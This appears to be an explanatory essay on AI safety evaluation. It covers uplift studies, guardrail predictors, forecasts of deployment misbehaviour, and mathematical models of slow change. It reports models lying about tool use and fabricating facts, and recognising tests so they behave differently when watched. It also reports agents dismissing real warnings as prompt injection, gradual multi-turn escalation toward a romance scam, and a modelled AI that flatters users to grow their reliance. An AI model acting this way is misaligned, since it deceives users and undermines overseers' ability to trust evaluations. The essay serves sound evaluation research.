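U, the uplift, is the score people get with the model divided by their score alone. S is the joint score divided by the higher of the two solo scores, so S is above 1 when the pair does better than either would alone. Suppose people complete 20% of the tasks, the model 50%, and the two together 40%. Then U is 2 and S is 0.8. The model doubles the number of tasks these people complete, but the pair completes fewer than the model does alone. A benchmark of the model alone would measure only the 50%. If people complete no tasks alone but some with the model, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new capability.

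Past studies of this kind are hard to interpret. In an OpenAI experiment with 100 people on research tasks related to biological threats, the uplift was 1.15, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic found a significant uplift of 2.5 from Claude Opus 4 when people drafted plans for acquiring bioweapons. For an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one Anthropic evaluation of this task found a significant uplift of 2.1 and another found a non-significant 1.5. Small studies can easily miss a real effect, so Vaccaro and colleagues want enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would cause concern, for example a fivefold uplift.

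Testing a person and a model together still requires simplification. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to carry out an attack, so they use safer tasks and hope that performance carries over. Most such studies also reveal little about slow change unless participants return often enough to learn how to use the model. Because a large study can take months, Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, based on how the two were related in past studies. They would run new trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. Their review lists only nine evaluations, several with no published uplift figure, so there is little data for such estimates yet.

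### When an agent reacts to its guardrail

Coupling matters even when no people are involved. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, studied safeguards that predict the consequences of an agent's next action before the agent takes it. They tested four agent models with no predictor, with a predictor that the agent could consult or ignore, and with one that could block an action and make the agent revise it. These are the results on digital office tasks, scored from 0 to 100:

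| Agent model | Safety, no predictor | Safety, optional advice | Safety, blocking | Completion, no predictor | Completion, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking improved all four safety scores, though it used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). On household tasks, blocking raised the share of runs in which the agent finished the job safely from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but lowered it from 28% to 21% for GLM and slightly for the other two models.

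Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Without any predictor, Qwen's safety score on the office tasks ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three sets of runs. On the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the optional predictor, yet its rate of safe success was 5.5 points lower when the predictor was available. The harm to Qwen from optional advice seems less likely to be chance, since its safety score fell by 3 to 6 points with each of three different predictors.

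On the office tasks, the agents changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations with the advice, but Zhao and colleagues recorded unsafe-to-safe correction rates of only 0% to 20%. In one case, an agent received a forecast of zero risk and published a document without checking further, much as a reviewer might check less carefully when a filter is in place.

Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the blocking predictor's output for Qwen. When they replaced its explanations with irrelevant text but kept its verdicts, safety rose by 3.5 points and task completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed both the verdicts and the explanations, the safety score reached 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets very little done has few chances to break a rule, so a better safety score didn't show that the agent had used the forecasts well.

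A tester who only checked the predictor's accuracy on recorded actions would have missed all this. The study is good evidence for testing a safeguard together with the agent it is meant to restrain. However, the agents reacted within a single task in a controlled environment, so the study did not test whether human reviewers grow careless over months. Zhao and colleagues also worked out what was happening by changing one thing at a time, as defenders of simplified tests recommend.

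### A claim that no result could contradict

Extending the same approach to people and institutions is much harder. Trivedi and colleagues say that the other parties in a dynamic evaluation must adapt strategically, that testers must decide how deeply each party models the others and which equilibrium they are measuring, and that scores must be comparable between runs and systems. They know of no existing approach that meets all these requirements.

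A simulation also needs a rule for how people adapt, and the tester has to observe real reviewers to choose the right one. A tester could program a simulated reviewer to become 5% less careful after every quiet week. The evaluation is then dynamic, because the reviewer responds to the filter, but the tester has still chosen the response. If real reviewers become only 1% less careful each week, or recover after a holiday, the simulation could be less accurate than a test that holds vigilance fixed.

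Deciding where the "whole system" ends is also hard. If a six-month office trial goes well, a critic can say that it left out competitors or regulators, or that it should have lasted five years. For people worried about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence to AI, the system is at its widest and includes all of society. Nobody can run a controlled trial on all of society before releasing a model.

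Trivedi and colleagues consider the objection that AI has not yet caused a catastrophic failure of coordination. They point to harms they say it has already caused, such as political polarisation, and add that there may have been no catastrophe because systems are still weak or people have had too little time to adapt. They warn that by the time the evidence is undeniable, the technology may be too entrenched to change easily. This is a reasonable argument for caution. But if bad outcomes support the theory and good ones only mean that too little time has passed, a company can't use the theory to decide whether to install a filter.

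A useful claim about slow change has to name the variable that will move, how far, and by when. "Reviewers will adapt to the filter" is almost certainly true but doesn't help the company decide. "The reviewers' catch rate will fall below 50% within six months" would mean that the filter does net harm, and the company could test this by slipping known harmful actions into the reviewers' ordinary work.

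## The case for treating a simplified test as a checkable forecast

A safety test can also produce a forecast that later events could contradict. Before releasing a model, a developer could predict that it will help with violent crime in 16 of every 100,000 replies, then count how often it does so after release. Nobody has to settle beforehand whether the test left out something important, because an important omission should make the forecast wrong. After several releases, the developer has a record of how accurate its forecasts were, which helps people decide how far to trust the next one.

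A forecasting record covers only the outcomes that someone counted, for as long as they kept counting. A forecast can also come true because little changed, so it needs comparing with cruder guesses. Researchers at OpenAI have tried this with ChatGPT, and they published the forecasts they got wrong as well as those they got right.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), take conversations that people had with an old model and let a new one continue them. They call this *deployment simulation*. If Y is the old model and X the new one, it works as follows:

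1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest. The part they keep is the *prefix*, and it can include many earlier messages and replies.
2. X writes the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
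4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze a grading instruction for each. A grader model labels the replies, and the share it labels as misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same frozen instructions to real conversations with X and compare the two rates.

The rate of some misbehaviour is r(X → Y) when X continues Y's conversations, and r(X) in X's real use. The forecast is that r(X) will equal r(X → Y). Having X continue Y's conversations is a prescribed test, because the user's messages are fixed before X writes anything.

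The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from people who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and OpenAI removed identifying details. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These included disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and dishonesty, such as inventing web search results.

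### Hits and misses

A forecast is most convincing if the forecaster wrote it down before anyone could know the answer. Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the outcomes. The main forecasts were therefore blind, but not finished before release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

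The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared their method, deployment simulation, with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The tests cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three changes of model. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of those, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

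Two details make this result less impressive. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where its measured failure rate was zero for every model, so it couldn't predict a change in either direction. Also, a developer can't tell before release which rates will change much. Across all 27 comparisons, large and small, the scores were closer, at 20 and 16.

A cruder rival was harder to beat. It simply assumes that each rate "will remain unchanged from the preceding model's deployment". These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

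| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

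"Calculator hacking" is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast of its rate was 21 times too low. It predicted a steep fall, but the rate tripled, so assuming no change would have been much closer.

To compare the methods overall, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the real count. If K of N replies misbehave and the forecast rate is *p*, the score is

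L(*p*) = −[K log *p* + (N − K) log(1 − *p*)] / N,

and lower is better. Deployment simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. An error of the same factor costs more when the misbehaviour is common, so a few categories dominate the average. The simulation gained a lot by foreseeing the rise in lying about tools, then lost almost exactly as much on fabricated facts. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

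Assuming no change is bound to work well where little changes, but it can never predict a change. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer who wants early warning of changes therefore has some reason to use the simulation despite the tie, though it will sometimes raise false alarms.

The evidence that it predicts rates better than Challenging Prompts is also modest. It was more accurate in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in Challenging Prompts after seeing the outcomes, and they don't count the result as confirmation. The forecasts they registered before release were not statistically significantly more accurate than those of either rival method.

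### Where the errors came from

After release, the researchers could also have GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own real use. This let them split each error into two parts. *Environment fidelity* error arises when the simulated setting differs from the real product. *Prefix fidelity* error arises when conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one. Written as ratios,

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

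The left side is the full error. Only the conversations differ in the first bracket, so it is the prefix error. The second bracket compares GPT-5.4 in the simulator with GPT-5.4 in the product on the same kind of conversation, so it is the environment error. The two errors can cancel, so if they were 0.5 and 2, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the worst misses. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking forecast. They suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed.

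The prefix error is more closely related to slow change. It comes from the difference between conversations before and after release, with the model and the setting held fixed. This is close to the effect through *y* in the filter example, but it also includes changes the new model did not cause. A factor of 2.5 is much smaller than 21, but a 2.5-fold rise in the reviewer's miss rate would cancel the benefit of the 60% filter. The prefix error is also harder to remove, because nobody has a record of conversations with a model that isn't out yet.

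In preliminary experiments, running the simulation for several turns, with a simulated user answering the new model, did not meaningfully improve it. The researchers don't say why, but the design may explain it. The prefixes already contain real messages from every stage of a conversation, so a sample includes many tenth replies as well as first ones. The grader also labels only the last reply. And if the simulated setting is the main source of error, adding more simulated turns won't help.

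### Which slow changes the check covers

The GPT-5.2 conversations date from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, and the researchers counted GPT-5.4's misbehaviour from 12 to 26 March. The check therefore covers roughly six to fifteen weeks of change in what people ask and how they ask it.

Results from an older set of conversations hint at how forecasts perform over longer periods. WildChat is a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts that started from WildChat missed by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those that started from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. Roughly two years of change in how people use chatbots made the forecasts worse but not useless. Some of the loss may be unrelated to time, since WildChat's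 users were volunteers who got free access in return for sharing their chats.

Williams and colleagues also found that, in the typical category, rates varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Users may not have caused this variation, because OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during these periods. Whatever the cause, a single count after release can be a poor guide to the months that follow.

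Each new forecast starts from fresh conversations, so the method accounts for gradual changes in use without anyone having to predict them. But a series of accurate short-term forecasts can hide a large total increase. If a misbehaviour became 5% more common with every release, a forecast of no change would be nearly right each time, yet after 20 releases the rate would be 2.7 times as high. To notice the increase, someone has to compare the latest rate with the first one as well as with the last forecast.

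The check does not cover other slow changes. The count for GPT-5.4 ended three weeks after release, before most habits would have had time to form. The study left out business accounts and, for its main forecasts, Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One would expect to find reviewers who approve an agent's actions in both. The grader processes only text. It can find replies that encourage emotional reliance, which were three times as common as forecast, but it can't detect whether anyone came to rely on the model, whether a competitor cut corners, or whether a new law passed.

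New abilities are a problem too, because old conversations contain no requests for things the old model couldn't do. The researchers warn that their results don't show robustness to a sudden change in a model's abilities. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is also unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million, so the method doesn't replace staged tests of rare dangers.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour did somewhat better. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers show that the audit would have found it before release. This is a single success, shown in hindsight, and the misbehaviour was fairly common.

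### Tests that a model can recognise

Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise. Models could already spot tests in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study from that year in which nine models read 1,000 records and judged which came from tests. On agent tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95, compared with 0.996 for human reviewers and 0.5 for guessing. All the models labelled too many records as tests.

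Williams and colleagues measured the same ability in GPT-5.2. They also measured how often its reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) or showed metagaming. They compared ordinary ChatGPT use with the simulation, with a set of tests for scheming, and with the programming tasks in SWE-Bench.

| | Real use | Deployment simulation | Scheming tests | SWE-Bench |
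|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 29.1% |

GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In chats, the simulation removes these cues because everything before the new reply is real.

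Agents are harder to simulate. An agent may use its tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on files and websites that have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had a second language model simulate the tools' results. They gave it the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services.

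They tried this on sessions in which OpenAI staff used Codex. A judge built on GPT-5.4 compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A newer model might do better than that judge. OpenAI wrote in December that inconsistent tool results can reveal a simulation even when the task comes from real use. According to the system card that Mowshowitz reviewed, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has also begun building test scenarios from real internal transcripts. But according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than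 its researchers believe.

Evaluation awareness is therefore also a slow variable. This alone could make a good record with the GPT-5 series out of date, and a developer would find out from the count after release.

### Six models in a test and in use

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six OpenAI models respected warnings less often in a test than in real use. Their test gives an agent a long task in which it comes across a warning, and checks whether the agent respects it. For comparison, they looked for similar decisions in real Codex sessions, with identifying details removed. The gap is the difference between a model's success rates in the two settings.

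The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, Infobae reports. This is the reverse of the usual worry that a model will behave well only while someone is testing it. The models said in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more. They succeeded in 46.1% of test runs overall, compared with 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings and 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read, and the agent should ignore them. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for planted text will therefore ignore it too, and may think that this is the safe thing to do.

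These figures alone don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour. Some warnings may have looked less convincing, which would make a model more likely to suspect an attack and also more likely to carry on. So Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective moved the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one moved it substantially in the opposite direction.

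The two researchers caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones, and that six models are a small sample. If the real warnings were clearer than the invented ones, that would explain some of the gap.

The gaps between test scores and results in use differ by as much as 27 points, so a developer can't correct for them by adding the same number to every score. Two models whose test scores are less than 27 points apart could in principle swap ranks in use. OpenAI found that better scorers still tended to do better in use, which suggests that this didn't happen often among these six models. But the next model may misread the test in some new way, so developers would need to recheck any correction for each new model.

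A test can also predict improvement without getting the rates right. OpenAI built tests from its long-task model's failures and found that improving performance on them also led to safer behaviour in use. It also argued that test tasks should last as long as real ones.

### One reply or a whole conversation

In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic objects to single-prompt tests, as Ibrahim and colleagues do, but goes further on conversation length. People get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Tests of single requests may have little left to measure, since Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude Opus 4.1 and three Claude 4.5 models responded appropriately to requests that carry a clear risk between 97.2%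 and 99.3% of the time.

In one of the paper's examples, described by Business Standard, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, and over several messages the requests turn into preparation for a romance scam. Each question could look harmless by itself. In Anthropic's method, a second AI model plays the user and responds to the tested model, so the conversation can go differently each time. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. Cisco, which sells AI security products, found a similar pattern in 15 models, with attacks succeeding 2% to 65% of the time in one message and 8% to 88% over several, according to CFO Dive.

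Deployment simulation can include several turns of a real conversation, unlike the single-prompt tests Anthropic criticises, so that criticism need not conflict with the finding that simulating several turns added little. If a real user spent four messages working towards a scam, all four can be in the prefix, and the new model then writes the fifth reply. The simulation leaves out how that user would have reacted to the new model's earlier replies. If the old model refused at the second message and the user gave up, a new model that would have played along is never tested on the rest of the scam, because the old conversation contains no third message. After release, such cases would add to the prefix error, which stayed within a factor of about 2.5 for GPT-5.4.

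The two methods also serve different purposes. OpenAI's researchers sampled at random to learn how often ordinary use goes wrong. Anthropic's example, like other staged tests, concerns what a model will do if a particular situation arises, in this case when a user is persistent.

Counting a conversation as a failure if any reply is bad makes the results of single-reply and multi-reply tests look further apart than they are. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving a bad reply at every turn, regardless of what came before. It will give at least one bad reply in about 10% of five-reply conversations, since 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096. That is nearly five times the rate per reply, even though the model doesn't get worse as the conversation goes on. To show that a model does get worse, a tester has to compare the failure rate on the fifth reply with the rate on the first.

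Anthropic's simulated users make a test more coupled, but only for the length of a conversation. A developer could check how well they stand in for real people the way OpenAI checked its forecasts, by predicting what share of real conversations will contain an inappropriate reply and comparing the prediction with the actual share.

The count would be only as accurate as the grader. Business Standard reports that Anthropic warns an AI judge may pass a harmful answer because the answer includes a warning. If the same judge makes that mistake before and after release, the forecast and the count will match, but both will be too low. Some of the conversations therefore need human graders, who may miss harmful answers because they are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

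## When slow processes can safely be held fixed

Defenders of simplified tests and people who want to judge the whole system disagree partly about whether fast and slow change can be studied separately. Engineers and biologists often do this, and mathematicians have worked out when it is valid. The main condition is *timescale separation*, which means one part of a system settles much faster than another part changes.

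### Freeze, settle, release

The standard method has three steps:

1. Freeze the slow state *y*.
2. Let the fast state *x* settle, and record where it settles for each value of *y*. Call this *x*\*(*y*).
3. Let *y* move again, and assume that *x* is always at *x*\*(*y*).

In symbols, the full system is

ε d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *y*) and d*y*/d*t* = *g*(*x*, *y*),

where ε is roughly the time *x* takes to settle divided by the time *y* takes to change. The simplified system is

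d*y*/d*t* = *g*(*x*\*(*y*), *y*).

A prescribed test carries out the first two steps with *y* fixed at one value, *y*₀, and leaves out the third step, where slow change happens. If ε is small, the test accurately measures the harm at *y*₀. If reviewers lose their vigilance more slowly, that measurement stays accurate for longer, but the harm can end up just as high.

The method needs ε to be small. If the agent, the filter and the reviewer deal with each action within a day, and the reviewer's vigilance changes over four weeks, then ε is about 1/28. But users might also spend several weeks learning to word their requests so that the filter misses them. Users and reviewers would then change at similar speeds, so a tester couldn't treat either as fixed while the other changed.

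The fast state must also have a stable point to settle at, one it returns to after a small disturbance. The company in the earlier example that alternates forever between 10 and 30 hours of review has no such point.

How small ε has to be depends on how strongly the two parts affect each other. Carnevale, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Through the Lens of Operator Theory*, study systems that move in steps, where a number δ scales how far the slow part moves at each step. They prove that both parts settle if δ is below 1 and also below

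*c*(1 − *q*) / [*AB*(*c* + *L*)].

- *q* is the share of the fast part's distance from its settled state that can remain after one step.
- *c* is the share of the slow part's distance from its resting point that disappears in one full-sized step, if the fast part has already settled.
- *L* is the most that this full-sized step can change when the slow state changes by one unit.
- *A* is the furthest that *x*\*(*y*) can shift when *y* changes by one unit.
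- *B* is the most that the slow part's step can change when *x* is one unit away from where it should be.

*A* and *B* measure the coupling. If they are both 1, and *q*, *c* and *L* are all 0.5, the limit on δ is 0.25. Doubling both *A* and *B* lowers the limit to 0.0625, so the slow part has to move four times more slowly for the proof to apply. A system that exceeds the limit may still settle, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

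Carnevale and colleagues intended this result for algorithms whose designer can choose δ. A company has to find out how quickly its reviewers lose interest, because it can't set that rate.

### The filter over eight weeks

Suppose that *t* weeks after the filter arrives, the reviewer catches a share 0.4 + 0.4e^(−*t*/τ) of the harmful actions, where τ is four weeks. The catch rate starts at 80%, falls quickly at first and levels off at 40%. Since 4 harmful actions per 1,000 reach the reviewer, the number that gets through is

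4 × (0.6 − 0.4e^(−*t*/τ)) = 2.4 − 1.6e^(−*t*/τ).

The prescribed test measures the starting value, 0.8. After two weeks the value is 1.43, still better than the 2 that would get through without a filter. The value reaches 2 when e^(−*t*/τ) = ¼, which is at *t* = τ ln 4, or about 5.5 weeks. It is 2.18 by week eight and approaches 2.4 in the long run.

A good result at week two therefore says nothing reliable about week eight unless the tester knows τ. The tester also needs to know where the catch rate will level off:

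| τ | Catch rate levels off at | Week 2 | Week 8 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 40% | 1.43 | 2.18 | 2.4 |
| 12 weeks | 40% | 1.05 | 1.58 | 2.4 |
| 1.3 weeks | 60% | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.6 |

The filter looks useful at week two in every row. With a τ of 12 weeks, it still looks useful at week eight but starts doing net harm around week 17. If the catch rate levels off at 60%, the filter helps permanently, yet the numbers at the start and at week two are the same as in the top row. The company could not tell these cases apart by measuring only at those two times, however many actions it checked.

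By week four the numbers are 1.81 and 1.56. Because so few harmful actions get through, the company would need to check about 110,000 actions that week for the gap to be twice the typical chance variation. If it planted known harmful actions instead, about 250 would be enough. But planting that many would make harmful actions much more common, which might keep the reviewer alert and spoil the measurement.

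How long the decision matters is also important. If the agent takes 1,000 actions a week, the filter's early benefit keeps the total number of harmful actions below the no-filter total until about week 16. A company that planned to replace the whole system after three months would be right to install the filter, unless the same careless reviewers would also supervise the new system.

A tester can say how long a result remains valid without knowing the whole curve. It is enough to know the fastest rate at which the slow variable can get worse. Call this *v*, and let *h* be the most that harm can rise when the slow variable gets worse by one unit. If harm without the intervention would stay constant, the intervention remains better than nothing for at least

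*T* = [H(0, *y*₀) − H(1, *y*₀)] / (*hv*).

The filter's benefit in the prescribed test is 1.2, and each percentage-point drop in the catch rate lets another 0.04 harmful actions through. If the catch rate can't fall by more than 10 points a week, the filter is safe for at least 1.2 / (0.04 × 10) = 3 weeks. It actually breaks even at 5.5 weeks, because the catch rate falls more slowly over time. If the limit were one point a week, the filter would be safe for at least 30 weeks, so the company could rely on the prescribed result for 30 weeks and then measure the catch rate again.

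### Near a tipping point

At a tipping point, a small change in conditions moves a system into a different stable state. In the earlier example of an office with ten reviewers, the office soon recovers if four of them relax, but if five do, all ten can become careless. A filter that caused four reviewers to relax would do well in a trial, but the result could reverse if one more relaxed.

The freezing method can be inaccurate near a tipping point, even though systems usually change very slowly there and the fast part would seem to have plenty of time to settle. *Widespread quasi-steady state assumption in biological interaction modeling mischaracterizes system transitions* (Kim, 2026) shows this. Biologists use the term "quasi-steady state assumption" for treating the fast part as always settled.

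One of Kim's models is of a genetic switch, in which a protein increases its own production. When a chemical signal exceeds a critical level, the amount of protein jumps from low to high. Let *t*_Q be the predicted duration of the jump if the fast part is always settled. The actual duration is approximately

*t*_Q / √(1 − 2*b*/μ),

where μ is how many times faster the fast part is than the slow part. The number *b* measures the feedback from the fast part to its own settled state, and it is 1 in this model. When the fast part was four times faster, simulated jumps took about 30% longer than predicted. The formula gives 41%, because it is accurate only when μ is large.

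The error is proportional to the jump's duration, so it doesn't become negligible when the jump takes a very long time. The fast part lags slightly behind its settled state, and the lag feeds back into the slow part. Near a tipping point, a small nudge greatly changes how long the jump takes. Without this feedback, the lag would only add a short fixed delay.

Feedback can also work in the opposite direction and make the jump come sooner than predicted. If *b*/μ were −0.2, the jump would come about 15% sooner. This error is more worrying for a company that is counting on having time to react. A large enough gap in speed still keeps the error small. When *b* is 1 and the fast part is fifty times faster than the slow part, the error is only about 2%.

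A system that has just passed its tipping point can change so slowly that it looks settled throughout a short test. In the genetic switch, for example, the jump takes twice as long when the signal is a quarter as far above its critical level.

For systems that begin to oscillate, the assumption can give the wrong tipping point. In Kim's model of yeast metabolism, a small lag starts oscillations under conditions where the simplified version predicts a steady state. In a model of animals that forage together, a lag can delay or prevent the oscillations. This evidence comes from mathematics and simulations of biological systems. It gives testers a reason to look for feedback, but it doesn't show that offices or AI companies have feedback of the same strength.

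### Human ability and AI capability

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) applies the freezing method to the long-term effects of AI on people's thinking. The slow variables are reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and knowledge gained from learning and experience. Each supports the other. AI capability is the fast variable, and it can strengthen or weaken these links. This effect grows as AI becomes more capable relative to people.

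The researchers hold human abilities fixed and let AI capability rise to a ceiling, which depends partly on those abilities. They then let people change while AI stays at the ceiling. At every level of human ability they consider, the ceiling is stable, meaning that AI capability returns to it after a small disturbance. Tikhonov's theorem, a standard result about fast and slow systems, then guarantees that the simplified system stays close to the full one if AI changes much faster than people.

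The model's tipping point is a *fold*, where a stable resting state meets an unstable one and both disappear. Jolakoski and colleagues found it by letting AI weaken reasoning's contribution to knowledge. Without AI, reasoning rests at 87.7 and knowledge at 104.5, on a scale like that of IQ tests. The researchers then raised the part of AI's ceiling that doesn't depend on people. The fold came when that part reached 11.98, by which point reasoning had fallen to 50.9 and knowledge to 32.6. Beyond the fold, the model has no resting state with a positive level of knowledge.

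A feedback loop causes the fold. As human abilities fall, AI's ceiling falls too, from 51.9 at the reference point to 33.4 at the fold. But the combined human score falls much more, from 95.7 to 35.9. AI's relative capability therefore rises from 54% to 93%, which further weakens the link between reasoning and knowledge.

The theorem proves that the simplification is valid for these equations, and several numerical checks support the location of the fold. The evidence that the equations describe real people is much weaker. A fold appears only if AI at full strength would reduce reasoning's contribution to knowledge by at least 123%, making the contribution negative. The fold at 11.98 assumes a full-strength reduction of 150%, though AI is still below full strength there and has reduced the contribution by about 64%. If the full-strength reduction is 100%, there is no fold within the model's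 range.

The threshold also depends on what share of people's knowledge would last without support from reasoning, which the main version sets at 13%. At 30%, the threshold rises to 187%, and the fold at 11.98 no longer exists. The researchers' data on ageing don't determine which share is right.

None of the parameters for AI's effect on people comes from measurement. Jolakoski and colleagues varied them to see what would happen, and they know of no study that has followed people's thinking through several years of AI use. They chose the ageing parameters to fit an illustrative path from age 20 to 60. The value for AI's capability comes from published test scores, but putting it on a human scale takes judgement. For example, leaving out long-term memory raises AI's relative capability at the reference point from 54% to 72%.

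With other settings, AI makes people better off. Suppose that at full strength it makes reasoning fade 50% faster but also increases how much reasoning contributes to knowledge. If that increase is less than 50%, both knowledge and reasoning end up lower. Between 50% and about 94%, knowledge rises and reasoning falls, and above that both rise. Whether the long-run effect is positive or negative therefore depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

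Jolakoski and colleagues haven't tested what happens when people and AI change at similar speeds, and they say this could affect whether people reach the fold. The fold would stay where it is, because the resting states don't depend on how fast anything changes. But under more extreme settings the model also produces 31.5-year cycles in reasoning and knowledge, and Kim's results suggest the point where these cycles begin could shift.

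### An adviser whose influence grows with use

A much smaller model concerns one person and an AI that can only give advice. Such an AI might seem safe because the person can always ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, treats the person's reliance on the advice as a slow variable. Let *r*ₜ be the share of the person's actions that follow the advice in round *t*. Then

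*r*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *d*)*r*ₜ + *g*(1 − *r*ₜ),

where *d* is how quickly reliance fades and *g* is how strongly the AI's latest message builds it.

In each round, the AI can give its most useful answer or a flattering, slightly less useful one. Only the flattering answer builds reliance. The AI's reward is the user's approval. Oberman assumes that people who rely on the AI approve of it more, so flattery lowers approval now but raises it later.

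In the main example, reliance starts at zero and doesn't fade during a session. One flattering message costs 0.1 in approval and raises reliance to 0.01, which earns an extra 0.01 in every later round. The AI values each round 5% less than the one before. If it flatters the user in the first round of a 15-round session, it has 14 rounds in which to recover the cost:

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097.

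This is less than 0.1, and flattery in a later round would earn even less, so the AI does best by always giving the useful answer. With a sixteenth round, the total is about 0.102 and flattery becomes the better choice.

A tester who ran only 15-round sessions would find no flattery, even though the same AI would flatter users in slightly longer ones. In the filter example, a short test ends before the slow variable has moved far. Here, the length of the session also changes what the AI does from the start. But this assumes the AI plans for the session it is in. An AI that had learned to plan for long relationships and didn't know the test would end might flatter the user immediately, so a short test could detect the flattery.

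If the session never ends, the AI's best strategy is to build reliance for 64 rounds and stop when it reaches about 47%. Reliance rises by at most one percentage point per round, so it changes slowly compared with a single exchange. A test that held reliance fixed at zero would correctly show that the advice had no effect on the person's actions, but would miss the later loss of almost half the person's control.

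Oberman also proves that it is useless to check only that no single message can change the person's behaviour by more than their current level of reliance. Every possible message passes, because the person follows the advice only that often. A tester also cannot calculate a useful limit on the eventual loss from the starting level of reliance without considering how far ahead the AI plans.

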